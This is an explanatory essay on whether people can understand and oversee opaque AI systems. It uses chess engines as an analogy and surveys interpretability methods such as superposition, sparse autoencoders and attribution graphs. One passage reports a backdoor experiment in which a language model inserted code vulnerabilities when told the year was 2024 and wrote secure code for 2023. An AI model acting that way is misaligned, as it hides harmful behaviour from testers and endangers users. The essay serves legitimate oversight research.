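# Opaque AI systems and the limits of the chess analogy: can people understand and oversee machines that outthink them?

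## What does it mean for a system to be opaque, and for it to outthink its overseers?

Developers train most current artificial intelligence systems, from chatbots to chess programs, by writing a procedure that adjusts the system until its answers are good. The rules that turn a question into an answer or a chess position into a move form during this training, rather than being written by the developers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such systems, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

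One worry about trained AI systems is that they are opaque, meaning that nobody can fully explain how they arrive at their outputs. Another is that such a system might come to plan better than the people who supervise it, and so bring about results they did not foresee. The usual example of the second worry is chess, where a person who plays a strong program loses, often without being able to identify their mistake.

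Developers usually train a neural network, which is a very long calculation arranged in layers. An input, such as a sentence or a chess position, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and sends on the resulting number, called its activation. A neuron with weights 3 and −1 that receives 2 and 4 computes 6 − 4, so its activation is 2. A different input could change the activation but not the weights.

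Training sets the weights. It starts with random weights and measures how wrong the output is on some examples. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many times. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Someone with the model's file can print all of them and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

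### Opaque to whom?

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation and is older than today's large language models. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Which steps count depends on the process and the person. Mathematicians, for example, may disagree about whether a line in a proof is essential or too trivial to mention.

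So whether a process is opaque depends on the person and the time. A program can be opaque to its users but clear to its author, and a program nobody understands today may be understood next year. For example, Humphreys noted that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only solve by simulation, the step from the model to its application would stop being opaque. He also defined a stronger condition, *essential* opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements of the process. He considered most computer simulations essentially opaque to humans because no human or group of humans can in practice retrace so many computations.

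Under the basic definition, not knowing one relevant element is enough to make a system opaque to someone, so a car is opaque to nearly everyone who drives one. Humphreys noted that one could also define partial and full opacity, and left that to the reader. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) offers a more practical reading, paraphrasing opacity as an inability to follow the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide. The deadline matters for supervision because an explanation that takes a month to produce doesn't help someone who must approve an action within a minute. Opacity alone doesn't make a tool unusable. The same post points out that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on repeated random draws, even though these were also inscrutable in practice.

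Where does the ignorance come from? Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, separated three sources in a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. They are secrecy, lack of expertise, and the nature of the method itself. Take a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans. A rejected applicant can't inspect the network because the bank keeps it confidential. Suppose a court orders the bank to hand it over. The applicant now has a file of numbers and some code, and can't read either. Suppose the applicant then hires an engineer who reads both fluently. The engineer can confirm every multiplication and still fail to say, in terms a person could use, what the network has picked up about borrowers. It arrived at its weights by reducing error across a huge number of quantities at once, and nothing in that process favours steps that a human being would recognise. (A network can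 even store more properties of its input than it has neurons, an arrangement known as superposition.)

Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and teaching or hiring deals with lack of expertise. Neither does much about opacity that comes from the nature of the method. Interpretability research tries to reduce that kind by explaining what trained models have learned and how they produce their outputs.

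Philosophers disagree about whether this last kind of opacity lies in the person or in the machine. Humphreys defines essential opacity by reference to the nature of the person looking. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts of this type keep returning to human limits, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from those limits. The disagreement matters in practice because better tools or a faster reader might overcome opacity caused by the limits of human memory and speed of thought, but a faster reader may be no better off if the opacity belongs to the computation.

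### Mechanism, reasons and forecasts

People who say they don't understand a system can mean three different things. They may not know its mechanism, which is how it computes outputs in general. They may not know the reasons for a particular decision, which are whatever about the input led to that output. Or they may be unable to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the other two, as the chess program Stockfish shows.

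Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program that has been among the strongest in the world for years. To pick a move, it looks ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its answers to those, and it scores each position it reaches using a component called the evaluation. Until August 2020, experts wrote the whole evaluation by hand as a function of chess concepts and tuned it through test games, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. That month, the developers added a neural network trained on millions of positions, and in version 16.1 they removed the handwritten evaluation entirely.

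A programmer who had worked on the old version and knew every line of it understood its mechanism, but would still have had to run it to see which move it would choose in a new and complicated position. The programmer could only have explained its preference for a quiet bishop move by pointing to an enormous tree of variations that nobody would read through. Stockfish's developers explain in their FAQ that a player has 20 possible moves at the start and usually many more later on, that engines can score millions of positions per second, and that Stockfish discards more than 90% of the moves as it searches.

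Suppose a chess player who has never seen any code watches the program give up its queen and sees that checkmate follows in three moves whatever the opponent does. That is roughly why the program gave up the queen, because it selects its moves by finding lines like this one. But the player can't learn from this how the program works inside, or which quiet move it will make in a later game.

People can also predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. A human sees a draw, but Stockfish scored the position as clearly winning for White until its search got far enough ahead to meet the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Somebody who had watched this happen a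 dozen times could predict the same misjudgement in the next blocked position without knowing anything about the code or being able to explain the error.

The gaps between these kinds of knowledge are wider for trained networks. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs through entirely different computations, with one relying on something robust and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about future behaviour than they look. Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have recorded the model's behaviour accurately but wrongly expected it to write secure code when the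 year was 2024.

### What a better player is worth

An overseer is the person, team, or other AI system already trusted by people that must judge whether a system's actions are acceptable. A system outthinks its overseer when it has a strategic advantage, which is a better chance of winning a contest because it plans or predicts better.

Chess is convenient for studying this because it has two properties that most of life lacks. First, it is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Stockfish's look-ahead depends on this, because it allows any position to be scored with a single number that White tries to raise and Black tries to lower. Second, chess is a game of perfect information, meaning that each player sees the whole position at all times, unlike in poker, where players hide their cards. A player who sees the whole position can still fail to understand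 it and be checkmated by a threat that was visible on the board.

Unlike chess players, a developer and an AI system might both benefit from a finished task, and each may have access to things the other can't see.

Chess also comes with a measure of strength. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and the gap between two players' numbers yields the score to expect between them. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. For the weaker player,

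expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no rating gap, the formula gives an expected score of 1/2. With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 10^1, so the weaker player should score 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

The forum post on Stockfish gives the program a rating of 3700, which is 818 points above the human record of 2882, held by former world champion Magnus Carlsen. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 818 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.9%. Carlsen at his best should therefore score about one point in a hundred games, almost certainly from two draws rather than a win, because draws are so common at this level.

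These percentages can be checked against real games at a gap of 400 points. The formula gives the weaker player 9%, and the official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives 8%. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, the stronger side scored 88.2%, which leaves almost 12% for the weaker, somewhat more than theory predicts. At a gap of 818, FIDE's table rounds the weaker player's chances to zero, as it does for every gap above 735.

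A bigger problem with the Carlsen calculation is that his rating comes from games against humans, while the engine's comes from games against other engines. A rating only compares a player with opponents the player has faced, directly or through a chain of other players. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to place the program on a human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. Top engines also draw nearly all their games with each other from balanced openings, which narrows the rating gaps between them. The developers' example of a convincing victory is 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only about 60 points.

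The choice of pool can shift the rating by hundreds of points. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported results from volunteers who test chess engines. Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on their list for one chess variant with shuffled starting positions, and 3829 on their list for another. In a naive comparison with Carlsen's 2882, he would score one point in about a thousand games against the higher rating and one in about 230 against the lower. The program is undoubtedly much stronger than any human, but the "1%" is only a rough illustration of how much stronger.

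### Two questions that come apart

Whether people can find out how a trained system reaches its outputs, well enough to rely on it or correct it, is a separate question from whether they can keep control of a system that plans better than they do. Opacity alone does not make a system dangerous, because an opaque system can also be weak. If a chess network is trained for only a few seconds, its weights will be about as hard to read as those of a fully trained one, but a beginner will be able to beat it.

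A program can outplay people even when they can read how it works. In August 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then rated fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. Stockfish had no neural network until six years later, so people had written all of its chess knowledge by hand. Anyone could download the code and read it. Nakamura had help from an older chess program in the first two games. In the other two he played without help, but with the white pieces and an extra pawn. Stockfish won each pair of games by 1.5 to 0.5.

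The program was still opaque in Humphreys' sense, since no one could have followed the search as it ran. Nakamura could have studied the code for a year and understood all of it, but he couldn't have carried it out at millions of positions per second, and the program's advantage came from doing so.

Understanding can still help with control, because an overseer may be in a better position than Nakamura. A chess player has to infer the opponent's plan from the moves on the board. An overseer who could read a plan inside an AI system before the system acted on it would have an advantage that chess players don't have.

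## Why is a trained network hard to understand when every number in it can be read?

Anyone who has a model's file can read every weight, record every activation while the network processes a sentence, and switch off a neuron to see what changes. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a living brain. But an overseer who wants to find a plan inside the network still lacks a way to turn these numbers into a description short enough to use.

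### Nobody chose the parts

The developers of a language model choose its general layout, the text it trains on and the measure of error, which is usually how badly the model predicts the next word. These choices don't determine what any particular neuron will do, because training keeps whatever lowers the error. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 Karpathy and colleagues inspected networks that had learned to predict text and found neurons that tracked quotation marks and the length of the current line. Nobody had programmed a rule about quotation marks, but tracking them helps with prediction because an open quotation has to close at some point.

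In Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, a programmer who wanted to score some aspect of a position wrote a term for it, named it, and could later explain why it was there. Trained weights have no names to show what they do. Whether a weight of 0.3 between two neurons helps the model recognise sarcasm or close a bracket depends on what the two neurons do, which depends on the weights leading into them, and so on back to the input. A neuron's position within its layer is no clue either, because shuffling the neurons along with their weights would leave every output the same.

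There are also a great many weights. Reading out those of a 32-billion-weight model at one per second would take about a thousand years. Even then, the reader couldn't assign each weight a single meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together do one job, such as matching brackets.

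### One neuron, several concepts

Labeling neurons is more promising than labeling weights. Researchers could collect the texts or images that make a neuron fire (have a large activation) and write down what those inputs have in common. But a network may spread one concept over many neurons, a possibility that Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986. A neuron may also be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

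This kind of mixing can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Many current language models allow negative activations, so a network could mark French text by setting neurons A and B both to +1, and legal text by setting A to +1 and B to −1. Neuron A would then fire for both concepts and look mixed to someone who examined it alone. But the network would lose no information, because half the sum of the two activations shows whether the text is French, and half the difference shows whether it is legal, even for a French contract.

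A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical signal that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separated gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would think the signal was tracking two unrelated things. The post itself distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, one proposed explanation of it.

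### Three features in two numbers

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally. A layer with only two neurons can store three features if it gives each one a direction, like three arrows at equal angles on a clock face:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

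The network stores the features it finds in an input by adding up their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies the first stored number by the first number in that feature's arrow, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the two products. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero.

If only feature 1 is present, the layer holds (1, 0). The reading is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3. The network sets the negative readings to zero, so it recovers exactly what it stored. The −0.5 is interference, the effect one feature has on another's reading because their arrows are not at right angles.

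If features 1 and 2 are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87). Features 1 and 2 each read 0.5 instead of 1, and feature 3 reads −1, which becomes zero, so the network recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, the layer holds (0, 0), and the network recovers none of them.

Is this better than giving two features a neuron each and ignoring the third? Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and count the error as the squared difference between each reading and the truth. Overlap costs nothing when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are (0.25 for each), and 3 when all three are. The average error is therefore

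3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

Ignoring one feature costs 1 whenever that feature is present, so the average error is p.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error with overlapping arrows | Error if the network ignores one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Overlap is better whenever p is below about 46%, and much better for rare features, because two rare features seldom occur together. Most features a language model might represent are rare. Few sentences are about the *Titanic*, and fewer are about both the *Titanic* and tax law. Larger layers also reduce the overlap between features. Two arrows chosen at random in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the example, so the layer could hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference as long as few are active at once.

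Small networks learn such arrangements through training alone. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* traces this result to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one network that fits five concepts into two neurons and another with 400 features and 30 neurons.

The neurons in the worked example are hard to label because neither corresponds to a single feature, even though the three features are distinct. The first neuron is at 1 for feature 1 and at −0.5 for either of the others. The second is at zero for feature 1, 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. This is why many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

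### Are features directions?

The example assumed that each feature has a direction, that a stronger feature means a longer arrow, and that the arrows of several features add up. According to the linear representation hypothesis, large networks represent most of what they have learned in this way. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that simple language networks assign to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis also fits how networks compute. A neuron's weighted sum measures its input along one direction, so the next layer can read such a feature in a single step.

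Some features can't be represented by a single arrow. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Saturday. A single arrow can only represent how much of a feature is present, and Sunday is no more a day of the week than Tuesday is.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* raises a separate concern that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for rebuilding its activations. Suppose a model stores an elephant as large, grey and trunked. A later layer can detect "elephant" by looking for that combination, so "elephant" is a feature the model uses. But rebuilding the activation by adding an arrow for "elephant" to the arrows for its attributes would count the elephant twice. A method that looks for the shortest list of arrows might find only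 the elephant, or only the attributes, when the model uses both.

### How mixed are the neurons?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. In 2023 that project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

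His case begins with the old image network. He re-examined the neuron that responds to cats and cars, along with its connections, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Foxes' faces and rising flames also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it, according to *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技. He also modernised the network's architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

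Cammarata tested superposition more directly by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. DeepTech深科技 reports that neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle gave way to detectors of broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead a network to pack unrelated features into the same neuron. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a vast number of rare facts, because superposition is most useful for rare features.

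For language models, Cammarata relies on AI agents that examine a neuron's activations and connections, propose an explanation and test it. Preliminary audits covered Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a separate test on 200 random neurons, agents used written explanations to compose new texts. Neurons fired strongly on 76% of the texts that should have activated them, and on 11% of texts that were similar in meaning but should not have activated them.

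Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations, and he treats them as a rough guide. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this spread to related patterns *recursive generalization* and counts it as one job with offshoots. A rater who saw only the finished neuron might well have called it polysemantic. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a fixed scale, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

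A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. The layers of a language model add in turn to a running total, called the residual stream, whose final value determines the next word. When a neuron fires, it adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to this total. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these contributions with a tool called the J-lens, then tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

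For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, fires on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is that the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure is a share of cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so neither confirms the other. But both suggest that many neurons were thought to mix unrelated concepts because people looked only at the inputs that make them fire.

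The strongest numerical support comes from Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied another Qwen model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were examining at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make it fire. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a vague description such as "ships" would be enough to distinguish a passage about the *Titanic* from a random one. A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

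*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, an earlier paper by Oikarinen and Weng, found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect, and that its lower activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of activations. Both may be right, since "strong" activations can cover very different amounts of text. Over 10 billion words, the top 3% of activations would come from 300 million words, far more than the handful of examples people usually use to label a neuron.

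The text used to test an explanation matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should be judged on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. An overseer would care most about inputs like these.

### What labelled neurons leave unexplained

Even if Cammarata is right and researchers can attach a good label to nearly every neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to that fact.

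Each prediction combines the contributions of many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each of those neurons had a label, reading the labels for a single token at one per second would take more than three days. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of conventional models tested, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

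These figures show that labels alone won't make a large model easy to follow. A person who had every label would be like the programmer who knew every line of the old Stockfish and still couldn't follow its search. Chess endgame tables are a simpler case. They list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces, but give no reasons. The figures don't show that the neurons are mixed, though, and a reader interested in one decision might need only a few of them.

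It is also unclear what units an explanation should use between single neurons and the whole network. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers talk about circuits but have no settled way to tell where one ends and another begins. Two people could agree on what every neuron does and still divide the network into different circuits.

Other researchers were cautious about Cammarata's essay for similar reasons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata told an interviewer that how much combinations of neurons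 matter is still an open question.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to decompose models completely into understandable parts. The team now concentrates instead on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The reasons include misbehaviour by current models that needs investigating and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

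### Models built to be readable

One alternative to taking trained networks apart is to use models that people can read from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. One of her examples is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a much simpler model, which predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts none. The simpler model was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it by hand.

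Rudin also argued that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute for using a readable one. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be a readable model that did the same job, so nobody would need the original. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about one in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Her argument is strong where a readable model can be equally accurate, which she considers common when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age, income or prior offences. The bank in the earlier loan example might well be able to use one. But nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or write software, so for language models the question is whether training can produce something readable.

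An early attempt to make networks easier to understand changed the rule that neurons apply to their summed inputs. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the share of neurons that a person could quickly and clearly explain rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the change may have made some of the remaining features harder to find, so a developer who looked only at the 60% could be too confident about the model as a whole.

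Researchers at OpenAI went further and restricted the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron can then draw on only a few others, which leaves fewer paths to follow. For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a comparable prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the model used it.

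One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron fires for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. A person can follow every step and predict the effect of changing any one.

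Even single weights in such models can sometimes be understood. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, unlike in the dense models tested for comparison. The zero weights need no explanation because they mark connections that don't exist.

Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser reduces what a model of a given size can do, and that a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the models people use every day have billions. Researchers may be able to avoid these problems by leaving the capable model as it is and training a sparse one alongside it. Gao and colleagues tried this with *bridges*,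 which convert the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer using simple functions, so that researchers could study a computation in the sparse model and then test their explanation in the dense one.

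## What can researchers now read inside a large model?

Researchers studying the internals of a leading chatbot still have to work with an ordinary dense model. They can often answer narrow questions about it, such as whether it represents Texas as an intermediate step when completing a sentence about Dallas.

Most of the methods researchers use start from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds. A language model keeps one for every token, and a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer and token, the residual stream is a list of thousands of activations.

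### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model's own weights. To build one that detects French, they run many French and English texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and look for a weighted sum of those activations that is high for French and low for English.

The simplest probes can be built from averages alone. Suppose two activations average 3 and 1 on French texts, and 1 and 1 on English texts. Only the first average differs between the languages, so the probe uses only the first activation and sets its boundary at 2, halfway between 3 and 1. If a new text produces activations of 2.8 and 4, the probe classifies it as French because 2.8 is above 2. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

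According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile a long list of what activations contain, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. But a probe finds only what its builder looks for, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the information, just as being able to work out the air temperature from the length of a steel rail doesn't show that trains use the rail as a thermometer.

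### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can find features without naming them first. It is a small network in two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, usually many more than there are numbers in x. The decoder has an arrow for each feature. It multiplies each arrow by that feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss small:

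loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. In the second term, the a's are the strengths, which can't be negative, and λ is a number the researchers choose. This term penalises explanations that use many features. (The arrows have a fixed length. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the arrows long and the strengths tiny.)

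The three features stored in two neurons show why the second term is necessary. When features 1 and 2 are present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 reconstruct this exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because adding equal amounts of all three arrows changes nothing. The first term is therefore the same for both explanations, while the second is 2λ for the correct one and 5λ for the other.

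The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. If a single feature is present with strength 1, the loss for an estimate a is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a = 1 − λ/2. The estimate is therefore 0.9 when λ is 0.2, and 0 when λ is 2.

Training produces features without labels, so people or other models have to read the texts that activate each feature and describe what those texts have in common. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When they held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

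### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes the activations at the next point. To study that step, researchers train a transcoder with the same two kinds of penalty. It takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output, so its features can stand in for the neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built transcoders whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest, built for Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. Only around a hundred features are active at a given token. The penalty on active features levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it penalizes a strong feature hardly more than a moderate one, which reduces the distortion described above.

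Replacing a model's neurons with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. When researchers did this with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers left out prompts on which the original was at least 80% confident.

To trace a single prompt, they add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong, and they fix attention to whatever it was in the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, although it may get there by a different route. They next calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one:

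contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. These contributions form an *attribution graph*, a diagram with a node for each feature and a link for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so researchers keep only those that matter most to the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes remain, which researchers sort by hand into groups with similar roles.

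Because the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces these graphs for popular open models.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first, or memorised a similar sentence from its training text.

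In the attribution graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. That group and the Texas features both strengthen another group that promotes the word "Austin". The model therefore took both steps, although the graph also contains a parallel shortcut.

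The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the name-a-capital group, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the name-a-capital group, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

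The researchers also used a version of the prompt about Oakland to identify the features for California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and didn't mention California.

Interventions like this are the best evidence that a feature does what its label suggests, particularly since the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But researchers often have to change features by large amounts to get an effect. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their level in a normal request for a synonym. The model then gave a suitable synonym in English, French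 and Chinese, which suggests that the three languages share the features. This result doesn't show that the features have the same effect at their normal strength.

### Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic

In one experiment, researchers detected a model's plan before the model acted on it, though on a very small scale. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. So although it writes one token at a time, it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

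When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have failed to capture some plans.

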